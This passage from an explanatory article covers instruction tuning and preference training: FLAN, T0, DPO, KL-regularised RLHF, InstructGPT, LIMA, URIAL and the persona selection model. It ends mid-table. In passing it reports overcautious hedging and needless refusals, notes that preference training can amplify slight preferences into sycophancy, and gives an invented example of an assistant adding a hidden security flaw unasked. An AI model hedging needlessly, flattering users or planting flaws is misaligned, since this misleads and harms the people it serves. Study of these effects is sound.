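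The FLAN and T0 results also differ on whether varied wording helps. Going from one template per dataset to ten made almost no difference to FLAN, while going from one dataset per cluster to four improved held-out scores by nearly 10% on average. For T0, 36 contributors wrote prompts in whatever style they liked. One prompt is written in the voice of a Quora administrator who wants to know whether he can merge two questions. Going from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of the 11 held-out datasets and narrowed the gap between good and bad prompts on 7. Adding prompts that altered the task, for instance by asking for a plausible question to fit a given answer, raised the median again on 9. Training on more datasets also raised the medians but did not reliably narrow the gap. Sanh and colleagues suspect that a model learns less from ten similar templates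 than from ten different ones, but neither study isolated this effect.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the instructions in the training data mattered, or only the practice on many tasks. They tuned one model on bare inputs and outputs, such as an English sentence followed by its French translation, and tested it with ordinary instructions. It averaged 37.3 over four held-out clusters, against 55.2 for FLAN. A model trained with the task and dataset name before each input reached 46.6. The training instructions therefore contributed something. However, the model tuned on bare inputs had been trained only to infer the task from the input, so the instructions in the test were a new format for it.

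### Misleading instructions

FLAN's and T0's scores come from models given correct instructions. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) tested what happens when the instructions are wrong. Its main test was RTE, an inference dataset with two possible answers. Webson and Pavlick placed different texts around the same sentence pairs and compared the models' accuracy.

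- Instructive texts ask for the right judgement, as in "Are we justified in saying that" before the second sentence.
- Misleading texts ask for a different judgement. Some are fairly close, such as whether the second sentence is a paraphrase, and others are far off, such as whether this is sports news.
- Irrelevant texts mention something else entirely, such as how long to boil bonito flakes for stock.
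- Null templates contain the two sentences and nothing more.

In most of the experiments, the models first trained on 4 to 256 examples with one of these texts. They learned as fast with irrelevant texts, such as a remark about soup stock, as with instructive ones. This held for models from 235 million parameters up to GPT-3, which got its examples in the prompt instead of through training. The models did much worse with null templates, and each did worse with at least one of the two misleading groups, so they can't have ignored the added text completely.

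These results are weaker evidence about instruction following than they may seem, because the correct answers in the training examples were always those of the inference task. Training a model on "Is this sports news?" with inference answers encourages it to disregard the question, and a person given the same examples would probably start to disregard it too after a while.

A cleaner test is to give a tuned model the misleading instruction without any examples. Only the T0 family did well enough without examples for this to be worth trying. The 3-billion-parameter T0 scored about the same with instructive and misleading instructions. The 11-billion-parameter version did worse when the instruction was irrelevant or far from the task, but not when it asked about paraphrase, which is odd because T0 was trained to identify paraphrases. Webson and Pavlick checked 30 of the RTE pairs and found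 17 where the second sentence follows from the first, but only one paraphrase, so a model that correctly answered the paraphrase question would have got roughly half of them right.

T0++, a version of the 11-billion-parameter model trained on more datasets, was the only model whose scores differed significantly between instructive texts and every other group. But it scored 78% on RTE when the text between the two sentences was "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with a proper instruction. All the sentences in RTE are grammatical, so a model that answered that question literally would output "yes" every time and score 52.7%. T0++ scored 72% when a complaint about Middle English inflections replaced the instruction.

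The answer words mattered far more. In one condition, "no" meant that the second sentence follows from the first and "yes" that it doesn't. After 32 training examples, ALBERT, the smallest model, had a median accuracy 22.2 percentage points lower with these reversed answers than with the normal ones. When the answers were "cat" and "dog", models often failed to reach 60% accuracy after 64 examples, even with a good instruction. The 3-billion-parameter T0 learned much faster from a misleading question with "yes" and "no" than from a correct question with "cat" and "dog". It is reasonable for a model to be sensitive to the meaning of "yes", but people easily learn an arbitrary code, and here the usual meaning of "yes" affected the models more than the instructions in the prompt did.

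A high score under a correct instruction therefore doesn't prove that a model followed it. T0++ could infer the likely task from two sentences and a yes-or-no choice. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (Kung and Peng, 2023) provides similar evidence from a different experiment. According to Hewitt and colleagues, removing either the task description or the worked example from the prompts reduced performance less than one would expect. T0++ did tell instructions apart to some degree, so Webson and Pavlick's results don't show that tuned models can't. Those results are also limited to one family of tasks and models from 2021.

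### Training on responses alone

Hewitt and colleagues approached the matter from the training side and removed things that instruction tuning supposedly needs. In what they call response tuning, the place for the instruction is empty:

loss(θ) = −(1/k) × sum over pairs of log p_θ(response | empty string)

A model trained only on responses learns what good responses look like but never sees the requests they answer. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B on only the responses from LIMA, a set of 1,030 carefully chosen request-response pairs. They then gave the models ordinary requests and had a judge model compare each response with one from the same base model after normal instruction tuning. The win rates are adjusted for response length, and 50% means equal quality.

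They also trained models on pairs from a single narrow task. The table gives the win rate of each version against normal instruction tuning.

| Training | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Responses only | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics (1,000 problems) | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems from their titles (571) | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs (374) | 16.9% | 10.4% |
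| Recipes (1,000) | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games (1,000) | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Response tuning achieves most of the effect of normal instruction tuning. An estimated share of slightly under 10% of LIMA's responses restate the request at the start, which could give the model the instruction that response tuning leaves out, but removing these restatements left OLMo's result almost unchanged. Llama still reached 41.8% when the labels "user" and "assistant", which might also have supplied the missing information, were replaced with the meaningless labels A and B.

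An invented example shows how this can work. Suppose a base model is given a request for a tiramisu recipe, and it assigns a probability of 0.999 to another request, 0.001 to a tiramisu recipe, and 0.000001 to the rules of kickball. If response tuning makes everything that looks like a good response 10,000 times as likely relative to the rest, then after the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the recipe has a probability of about 0.91 and the kickball rules about 0.001. The tuning didn't need to link tiramisu to its recipe, because the base model already gave the recipe a higher probability than other responses.

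Hewitt and colleagues measured how often a model gives the real response to an instruction a higher probability than a response to some other instruction. Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time before any tuning and 77.4% after instruction tuning. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%.

Models tuned only on poems, programs or mathematics still gave mostly ordinary answers to ordinary questions, with small traces of their training. The mathematics model often ended an unrelated answer with four hash signs and a number, as the solutions in its training data do. Its answers looked more like those solutions when the request was closer to a mathematics problem. The chess model was the exception, producing games almost every time, perhaps because chess games begin in so few ways. A model tuned for one job is therefore likely to answer other requests as well, and Hewitt and colleagues recommend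 testing it as thoroughly as a general chatbot.

They finally dispensed with training. Their adapter multiplies the base model's probability for each next token by a factor from three handwritten rules and rescales:

p(token | text so far) is proportional to p_base(token | text so far) × p_rules(token | text so far)

The rules make the end marker steadily more likely as the response grows, penalize any token already used in the response, and raise or lower the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. "I" and "We" become less likely because the base model tended to use them to refuse needlessly. With all three rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons, about the same as with the best narrow training. Without the rule about ending, it won 10.4%, and removing either of the other rules also lowered the win rate considerably.

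None of the rules refers to the instruction, so any connection between the output and the request must come from the base model. That connection can be loose. When asked how US states got their names, the adapted model described the country's size and its first European settlers, which is on topic and in the form of an answer but doesn't answer the question. The researchers also adjusted the rules by hand until the responses to a separate set of requests improved.

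Together, these experiments show that a model doesn't need to see instructions paired with responses, or a wide range of tasks, before it can respond sensibly to requests. This conclusion would be weaker if the pretraining data already contained instruction data, which nobody outside the developer can rule out for Llama 2. OLMo produced similar results, and its developers said they had not deliberately included any instruction data in pretraining.

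### The argument that tuning teaches a style

These findings are the best support for the common view that instruction tuning mainly teaches a style of response and leaves the model's abilities unchanged. On this view, base models already connect requests with suitable responses. FLAN's base model translated well after a few examples, and the ranking test showed a preference for the right response before any tuning. But the ranking test is easy, because the competing response came from a random other instruction and usually concerned another subject, so recognizing the subject would often be enough. The definition given above calls for a harder test, which would offer a summary and a translation of the same paragraph and change only the instruction.

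There is strong evidence that base models fail because suitable responses are too improbable compared with other continuations. Three rules that don't depend on the instruction raised the win rate tenfold, and much of the effect came from getting the model to end its response.

On this argument, tuning only has to make good responses more probable in general. Response tuning shows that this is enough for a large part of the improvement, but not that normal tuning does nothing else. The remaining gap to 50% was consistent across both models, and removing the instructions from FLAN's training data lowered performance by 18 points. Differences in the training data help reconcile the two results. LIMA's responses are full answers that show what a helpful reply is like, whereas many of FLAN's training outputs were a single label or a translation and reveal little about requests in general.

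The conflict tests should expose the weakness of a pure style account, because a style does not determine which of two instructions a model carries out. The results are mixed. T0++'s 78% on a question about grammar looks like a habit of doing inference on sentence pairs, which supports the sceptical view of what tuning had taught by 2021. But T0++ did distinguish proper instructions from closely related wrong ones, while T0, with the same size and pretraining but fewer tuning datasets, did not. Broader tuning seems to have made the content of the instruction count for more, which a pure style account does not obviously explain. Lambert also credits instruction tuning with teaching both format and the basis of instruction following, and associates style mainly with preference training.

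Tests of exact requirements fit the definition better than general ratings of quality do, because a requirement can change while the subject stays the same. On IFEval, one such test, the small Llama model that Yun and colleagues tuned did better than its base model but still failed most of the requirements. This result does not show how often the assistants in use in 2026 fail, since they are far larger and have had much more training after pretraining. Even for them, a good general rating would not show whether a response came from the instruction or from a sensible guess about what people usually want.

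## How preference training reweights the possible answers

Preference training needs people only to choose between responses that a model has already written, whereas instruction tuning needs them to write good responses themselves. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that such choices are often easier to collect than written responses. Because a choice gives the model no text to copy, developers have to turn many choices into a score for each response, then decide how far to shift the model's probabilities towards high-scoring responses.

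### From choices to a reward

For InstructGPT, people whom OpenAI had hired as labellers ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. A reward model then learned to predict their choices. It is usually a copy of the instruction-tuned model that outputs a single number, the reward, in place of token probabilities. The Bradley-Terry model links rewards to choices:

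p(response 1 preferred to response 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards. Only the gap between them matters, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. If the gap is 0, people choose each response half the time. If it is 1, they choose the response with the higher reward 73% of the time, and if it is 2, 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, so the reward measures how often people would pick a response over its rivals.

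The fitted gap between two answers' scores doesn't show why labellers disagree. If 60% of them prefer one answer, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, whether every labeller is nearly indifferent or two groups hold firm and opposite views. Disagreement was common in InstructGPT's data. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, two labellers agreed on about 73% of pairs, and OpenAI collected only one opinion on most pairs. In a separate test, reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by labellers whose data they were trained on and 70% of those made by other labellers, roughly as well as one labeller predicts another.

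### The objective and its optimum

Preference training by reinforcement learning looks for the distribution that maximizes this quantity:

expected reward − β × KL(tuned ‖ start)

"Start" is the model at the beginning of this stage, normally the instruction-tuned model rather than the base model. Without the KL penalty, the model that best met the training objective would give all its probability to the response with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) stress in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly.

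With the penalty, the optimum has an exact form:

p_opt(response | prompt) = p_start(response | prompt) × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it drops out when one compares two of them:

p_opt(1) / p_opt(2) = p_start(1) / p_start(2) × exp((r₁ − r₂) / β)

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a short way to see that nothing can do better. For any distribution p, the objective falls short of β × log Z by exactly β × KL(p ‖ p_opt). That shortfall is zero for p_opt and positive for every other distribution. (These formulas need natural logarithms, so KL is not in bits here.)

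Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the judges like B and C equally and prefer both to A. In the last row of the table, C's reward is slightly lower than B's.

| Rewards for A, B, C | β | A | B | C | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 1.46 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
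| 0, 1, 1 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 0, 1, 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.26 |

At β = 1, the starting distribution scores 0.40 on the objective, which is its expected reward with no KL penalty. Giving B all the probability raises the expected reward to 1 but incurs a KL penalty of 1.20, for a score of −0.20. The optimum scores 0.52. At β = 0.2, always producing B scores 0.76, which is almost as high as the 0.82 for the best mixture of answers.

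If B and C have equal rewards, B stays three times as likely as C at any β. If C's reward is 0.1 lower and β is 0.05, that ratio is multiplied by e², or about 7.4, making B about 22 times as likely as C. At β = 1, entropy rises instead of falling, because the reward shifts probability from the most common answer to rarer ones.

A value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, because doubling all the rewards and β together leaves the optimum unchanged. Papers also differ in notation. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) uses β for the inverse, so a larger value means a weaker penalty.

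### Direct preference optimization

DPO aims at the same optimum without reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for the reward:

reward = β × log(p_opt / p_start) + β × log Z

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the gap between two rewards, and Z cancels in that gap. This is convenient, since computing Z would mean adding up a term for every possible response. What remains contains only the probabilities that the tuned and starting models give to the two responses, so one can train the tuned model on the choices directly. For a pair with a preferred and a rejected response, the loss is:

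−log σ( β × log[p(preferred) / p_start(preferred)] − β × log[p(rejected) / p_start(rejected)] )

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) turns the reward gap between two responses into the probability that one is preferred over the other. Each training step makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and is weighted by the probability the model currently gives to the wrong ordering. This weight starts at 0.5 for every pair and falls to 0.12 once the preferred response's implied reward is 2 higher than the rejected one's. "Direct Preference Optimization" reports that training without these weights could make the model's text degenerate.

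An example shows that the target is the same. If two answers start out equally likely and 60% of judges prefer the first, the average loss is lowest when σ equals 0.6, which requires β × log(odds) = 0.41. With β = 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1 in favor of the first. The reward formula gives exp(0.41/0.1), also about 58.

### How a slight majority becomes near certainty

Odds of 58 to 1 are a probability of 98%. Six judges in ten preferred the first answer, and the optimal model would give it 98 times in a hundred. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, state the general rule as their Proposition 3.1. If a share p of the judges prefers a response to its one alternative, then:

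p_opt(response) is proportional to p_start(response) × p^(1/β)

This is the earlier optimum with the Bradley-Terry reward filled in. The table gives the probability of the majority's answer when both answers start at 50%.

| β | 55% prefer it | 60% prefer it | 80% prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 69% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 98% | 99.9999% |

At β = 1, the model reproduces the judges' split. Slocum and colleagues report that β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so typical training raises the judges' shares to a power between 10 and 100. The starting model can limit how much this favors the majority answer. If 60% of judges prefer an answer that the starting model gives 1% of the time, training raises it to only 37% at β = 0.1, but to 97% at β = 0.05.

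Whether this is a fault depends on what the 60% stands for. Rafailov and colleagues give a good reason to want amplification. If half of all people believe a misconception, a model should know about it but not repeat it in half its answers. Amplification also helps when raters make mistakes, as Slocum and colleagues acknowledge. In the dataset they used, raters disagreed on 37% of the pairs, probably largely through random error, and favouring the majority then works like taking a vote.

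Amplifying a slight preference does harm when both answers are worth having. Slocum and colleagues imagine a hard geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates work. By the same arithmetic, a model at the optimum for β = 0.1 would try coordinates at least once in ten attempts only 16% of the time, whereas a model that matched the 60:40 split would almost always do so. Dierking and colleagues raise the same concern about a slight majority in annotations pooled from many people. At these values of β, a slight preference among judges for answers that agree with them would also become strong sycophancy.

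Slocum and colleagues propose weighting the two parts of the KL penalty separately. KL divergence is a cross-entropy, which is high when the tuned model produces text that the starting model finds unlikely, minus the tuned model's own entropy. Standard training gives both parts the weight β. If the entropy gets its own weight α, the exponent on the judges' share becomes 1/α, and α = 1 restores the 60:40 split when the starting model gives both answers equal probability. In their experiments, values of α between β and 1 worked best, because response quality began to fall at high α.

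### Bayesian updating or collapse by design

Korbak and colleagues interpret the optimum as a Bayesian posterior. The starting probabilities are the prior, and exp(reward/β) is the weight of the evidence for each response. In the three-answer example at β = 1, this weight is 2.7 times as large for B and for C as for A. On this reading, the penalty supplies the prior that the evidence updates.

The Bayesian view also separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. For example, if the reward is pass or fail, one can sample from the starting model and discard the failures, without any training. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof of the equivalence to simulate reinforcement learning for black-box agents. Korbak and colleagues conclude that the penalty lets a model keep its original fluency and variety.

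*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same formula and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion.

- When two responses start equally likely, a small difference in reward produces an enormous difference in probability. With a gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, the better response becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.
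- When two responses have the same reward, as correct answers to a mathematics problem usually do, the optimum keeps their starting ratio. Lowering β removes wrong answers but never helps a rare correct answer catch up with a common one.

If this is right, better exploration or more computing power will not restore variety, because even perfect training would produce a narrow distribution. The conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) limits the claim to "common settings", namely weak penalties and equal rewards, and adds that a bonus for entropy alone causes the same problem when reward gaps are small.

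The two groups agree about the mathematics but make different assumptions about β and the rewards. Korbak and colleagues take the reward as given and admit that their account offers little guidance on settings such as β. Their conclusion about variety holds when β is about as large as the typical reward gap between acceptable responses. GX-Chen and colleagues assume that β is far smaller than the gaps, or that rewards tie exactly. In Bayesian terms, a β of 0.1 counts each judgement ten times, as if ten independent judges had made the same choice, and a β of 0.001 counts it a thousand times. Bayes' rule then gives near certainty too, and the weak point is treating one noisy judgement as a thousand.

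The argument from tied rewards is weaker, because with a tie, training preserves an imbalance that already existed among the good answers and does not reduce their variety. In the example with β = 0.05 and a tie, B has a probability of 0.75 and C has 0.25, which are the starting model's probabilities once A is ruled out. GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution multimodal only if all high-reward responses have a high probability, so an optimum with a very rare C would not qualify, even though training had not made C rarer relative to B.

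"Collapse" can also mean, more strictly, that a response's probability falls to exactly zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives a nonzero probability to every response that the starting model could produce, and concludes that a KL penalty prevents collapse. This guarantee is of little practical use, because a nonzero probability can still be negligible, like A's probability of about 4 in a billion in the last row of the three-answer table.

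GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to raise the reward of each rarer good response by just enough to cancel its lower starting probability. In the example at β = 0.2, C's reward would rise from 1 to 1.22, and B and C would each end up with a probability just under 0.50.

### Where training departs from the optimum

Reinforcement learning approaches the optimum by sampling. The usual algorithm in RLHF, proximal policy optimization (PPO), draws responses from the current model, scores them, and adjusts the model slightly to make high-scoring ones more likely. A response with a starting probability of one in a million will almost never be drawn, so training can't raise its probability, even where the formula would multiply its odds by thousands. Dierking and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by using multiple-choice questions, for which, unlike for free text, they can compute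 the expected reward and the KL penalty exactly.

The path of training matters as well. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens when training follows the reward term alone, in an idealized model with one adjustable score per answer. The ratio between two answers then changes at this rate:

d/dt log(p₁ / p₂) = p₁ × (r₁ − average reward) − p₂ × (r₂ − average reward)

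The push on each answer is multiplied by that answer's probability, so when two answers have the same positive push before this scaling, the more common one gains faster. In the three-answer example, the average reward starts at 0.4. B and C have the same reward, but B gets a push of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and C gets 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. By the time the equation has brought A down to 0.01, B has reached 0.95 and C has dropped to 0.04. In the optimum with the same value for A, B is at 0.74 and C is at 0.25.

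Sinha and colleagues say that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure. That seems too pessimistic for ideal training, which would eventually return B and C to their 3:1 ratio if the penalty stayed on. But when β is small, the penalty pulls the ratio back only weakly, and real training runs are short.

An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues shows how actual training can differ from the optimum. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to produce a random number, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer, and repeated the runs at several values of β. In all but one of the runs with unadjusted rewards, the model ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. At the optimum, equal rewards would have left the starting ratio unchanged, and no value of β could have made 2 more likely than 1. Yet a few runs evidently settled on 2. The optimum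 does not explain these results, but a feedback loop like the one Sinha and colleagues describe could, with chance early in training deciding the outcome of some runs. With the adjusted rewards, many runs gave both numbers almost equally often.

The penalty may also matter less in practice than the formula suggests. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. In one result it cites, the penalty raised the reward model's score for the same distance but didn't improve the quality that the score was meant to measure. PPO also restricts how far the model moves in each step, even when β is zero. The final distribution therefore can't be predicted from β alone.

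Errors in the reward change the probabilities of responses through the same formula as real preferences. Training can go too far because the reward is, as Lambert puts it, "at best a proxy objective". If the reward model overrates a response by 0.5 and β is 0.1, that response becomes about 150 times as likely, relative to the others, as it should be.

DPO avoids sampling during training but has other problems. It learns from a fixed set of response pairs, and if a different model generated them, the formula uses the wrong starting model. Rafailov and colleagues suggest first training the starting model on the preferred responses to reduce the mismatch. The loss also depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses change relative to each other. It can fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability drops faster, and the lost probability then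 goes to responses that no judge has seen. If every judgement of a pair favours the same response, the loss keeps falling however large the gap between the two responses becomes. Most pairs in a dataset like InstructGPT's have only one judgement, so the similarity between pairs and the end of training limit the gap, rather than β.

### What preference training added to InstructGPT

InstructGPT established this procedure for general instructions. OpenAI first tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, then trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts, and then ran PPO on 31,000 prompts. Labellers compared the 175-billion-parameter version with other models of the same size on new prompts from OpenAI's customers.

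| InstructGPT compared with | Share of comparisons InstructGPT won |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% ± 3 |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt | 71% ± 4 |
| GPT-3 tuned on demonstrations only | 73% ± 2 |

The last row comes closest to isolating the effect of preference training. A win rate of 73% corresponds to an average reward gap of about 1 under the Bradley-Terry model, the same as the gap between A and B in the example. The rows are not perfectly consistent. OpenAI's researchers rank the model tuned on demonstrations above GPT-3 with worked examples, but InstructGPT beat both about equally often.

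The labellers' own preferences had shaped the reward, but labellers who had contributed no training data favoured InstructGPT about as strongly. A more serious limitation is that preference training used new data and about twelve times as much computation as the supervised stage, so the comparison does not show what additional demonstrations would have achieved. Not every measure improved. With no instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT's text was about as toxic as GPT-3's, and the model tuned on demonstrations was the least toxic, although labellers liked its continuations least.

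Preference training also lowered scores on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Increasing β, which strengthens the penalty for moving away from the starting model, reduced reward considerably, and scores on two reading tests still never fully recovered. This suggests that distance from the starting model was not the whole problem. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training worked better. One likely reason is that the penalty applies only to responses to the training prompts and does not directly restrain the model on other text.

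The researchers also noticed that InstructGPT hedged too much. When they asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed the factors involved. They suspect that the reward model learned to favour hedging because their instructions told labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims.

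## How much of the base model's behaviour survives tuning

At its optimum, preference training only reweights responses that already had some probability under the starting model. Many researchers hold the stronger view that tuning mostly selects behaviour a base model could already produce with a suitable prompt.

The claim that a base model's behaviour survives tuning can mean at least three things. The first is that a tuned model's facts and skills come from pretraining, and tuning only makes them easier to use. A skill that no reasonable prompt could get out of the base model would be evidence against this. The second is that tuning changes only the tone, layout and length of responses, so a tuned model should give the same answers as its base model in different words. The third is that tuning selects a persona from the many characters the base model could already write, along with that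 character's opinions and habits.

Evidence for one version may give little support to the others. For example, if a model starts to refuse dangerous requests after tuning, that counts against the style version, because a refusal differs from an answer in more than wording. It doesn't affect the knowledge version, and the persona version predicts it if the character is conscientious.

### A thousand examples

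*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known form of the claim, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It combines the knowledge and style versions, holding that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

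LIMA is the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model fine-tuned on 1,000 pairs of requests and responses, about 750,000 tokens, with no preference training. The researchers took 750 of the pairs from web forums and the how-to site wikiHow, and wrote most of the rest in a uniform, helpful tone. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses to 300 new prompts with those of the leading assistants of April 2023. The workers rated LIMA's response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%.

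Zhou and colleagues also checked 50 responses by hand and found that 44 met the requirements of the prompt. Since 43 of the prompts resembled a training example in format, they tested 20 that did not, and the model met the requirements of 16. These samples are too small to show whether the underlying failure rates differ, even though the observed rates were 12% and 20%.

Most of these comparisons mix the effects of pretraining and tuning, because the rival assistants had other base models. The exception is a version of the same LLaMA model tuned on the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset, which LIMA outperformed with a fiftieth of the data. This is good evidence that a few carefully chosen examples can beat many ordinary ones, but it doesn't measure how much either dataset changed the model. Separate evidence would be needed to show that tuning on little data changes a model only a little,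 and later experiments with narrow training data cast doubt on that idea.

### Three examples in a prompt

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, went further and left out the training. Their method, URIAL, begins each prompt with 1,011 tokens that contain a general description of a helpful and responsible assistant and three worked examples. This text is similar to the invented conversations that Askell and colleagues gave their models, but shorter. The example responses imitate ChatGPT's style by rephrasing the question, giving a numbered list and ending with a friendly summary.

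OpenAI's models graded the responses to 1,000 requests on six qualities, using a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the scores for two of these qualities and the average of all six.

| Model | Helpfulness | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b, base, simple template | 3.05 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Llama-2-7b, base, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat, tuned | 4.10 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
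| Mistral-7b, base, URIAL | 4.57 | 4.92 | 4.63 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct, tuned | 4.36 | 4.75 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70b, base, URIAL | 4.72 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat, tuned | 4.50 | 5.00 | 4.67 |

The prompt gave two of the three base models a higher average score than their developers' tuning did. However, these scores depend heavily on style. With plain worked examples and no description of the assistant, Llama-2-7b averaged only 3.18, and its responses were less than half as long. Because the test so strongly rewards a ChatGPT-like style, it can show that a prompt is able to produce this style, but it may miss other things that tuning changes. Open models of that time, with or without URIAL, were still worse than OpenAI's at coding and mathematics, and Lin and colleagues say that such tasks and interactive agents may still need tuning.

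### Comparing next tokens

The same study contains the most direct early comparison of base and tuned models. The tuned model first generates a response at temperature 0. For each token in that response, the researchers give the base model the request and the preceding tokens, then check where that token falls in the base model's ranking of possible next tokens.

The base model Llama-2-7b ranked the token chosen by its chat version first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The share outside the top three was similarly small for two other pairs of models. The base and tuned models differed most on words such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and "Remember", and on words that open a refusal or a warning. In one example about dog breeds, they agreed on the answer, "Chihuahua", and on the breed's weight and length. The differences were largest at the start of a response and shrank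 as it went on.

These figures support the knowledge version fairly well, at least for everyday questions, but they support the style version less well because the base model never has to write a response itself. At every step it is given the tuned model's response so far, including the opening, which base models tend not to produce. Even at the average rate of agreement, the base model would choose the same first ten tokens only about 8% of the time (0.777 to the tenth power, treating positions as independent), and agreement at the start is below average. Much ordinary text is also easy to predict regardless of who wrote it, so the 77.7% would be more informative next to the same figure for text by an unrelated author.

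Comparing tokens by rank also misses changes in probability. If the base model gives its top token a probability of 0.3 and tuning raises this to 0.99, the position counts as unchanged, though the model has gone from many likely continuations to one.

Even when tuning changes only a few tokens, it can change the content of a model's answers as well as their style. "Sorry" at the start of a response leads to a refusal, and "No" instead of "Yes" reverses an answer. When Lin and colleagues asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, the Mistral base model with URIAL correctly answered that the company was now called Meta, while the tuned Mistral model answered that it had not. They suggest that tuning made the model forget. They also cite Wang and colleagues (2023), who found that tuning on one instruction dataset lowered a 13-billion-parameter Llama model's score on the MMLU exam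 questions from 42.5 to 30.3. The experiments on chat templates suggest that part of such a loss may come from an unfamiliar test format rather than from missing knowledge.

### Making the hypothesis precise

Later work has mostly questioned how much the early evidence established. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) points out that earlier studies show superficial methods achieving alignment "to a certain degree" but don't measure how much of that alignment is superficial.

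*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) raises the more basic problem that nobody had defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "subdistribution of formats". It also separates three arguments for the hypothesis: that a model needs few examples, that few of its weights have to change, and that a prompt is enough. The arguments rely on different quantities, so a critic can reject the hypothesis under one reading while a supporter defends it under another. The paper's remedy is a definition from algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces a given result.

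URIAL's prompt and LIMA's training set can be roughly compared by measuring both in bytes. At 16 bits per token, enough to pick one token from a vocabulary of 65,000, the prompt holds at most about 2 kilobytes and the training set about 1.5 megabytes. Both are tiny next to a base model with billions of weights. If 2 kilobytes get a base model to do a task well, nearly all the information the task requires must already be in the model. This argument has to be made separately for each task, and the result can differ between friendly answers to everyday questions and difficult programming. It also concerns only how much information tuning has to add, and a small addition can still change behaviour greatly, since 2 kilobytes are more than enough to turn a polite character into a rude one.

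### Training pairs as evidence about a character

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the persona selection model, which developed the persona version into a detailed theory. The theory holds that to predict a novel or a forum thread well, a language model needs some model of what each character knows and wants, so pretraining produces a model that can write a huge range of characters. Given a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", the base model continues with what such a character would plausibly write.

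The next premise is about tuning. Each training pair acts as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is:

p(character | pair) is proportional to p(character) × p(response | request, character)

Training gives more weight to characters who would probably have given this response and less weight to the others. This works like the weighted average over kinds of document, except that the average is over characters and the evidence comes from training instead of the prompt. The tuned model still has a distribution over characters, so the prompt and the conversation can shift it further. The last premise is that the resulting character's traits largely determine how the assistant behaves, including in situations that the training data never covered.

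Suppose the training data shows the Assistant handing over code with a hidden security flaw that nobody asked for. The numbers below are invented.

| Character | Weight before | Probability of writing flawed code unasked | Weight after one pair | Weight after ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful programmer | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.28 | under 0.001 |
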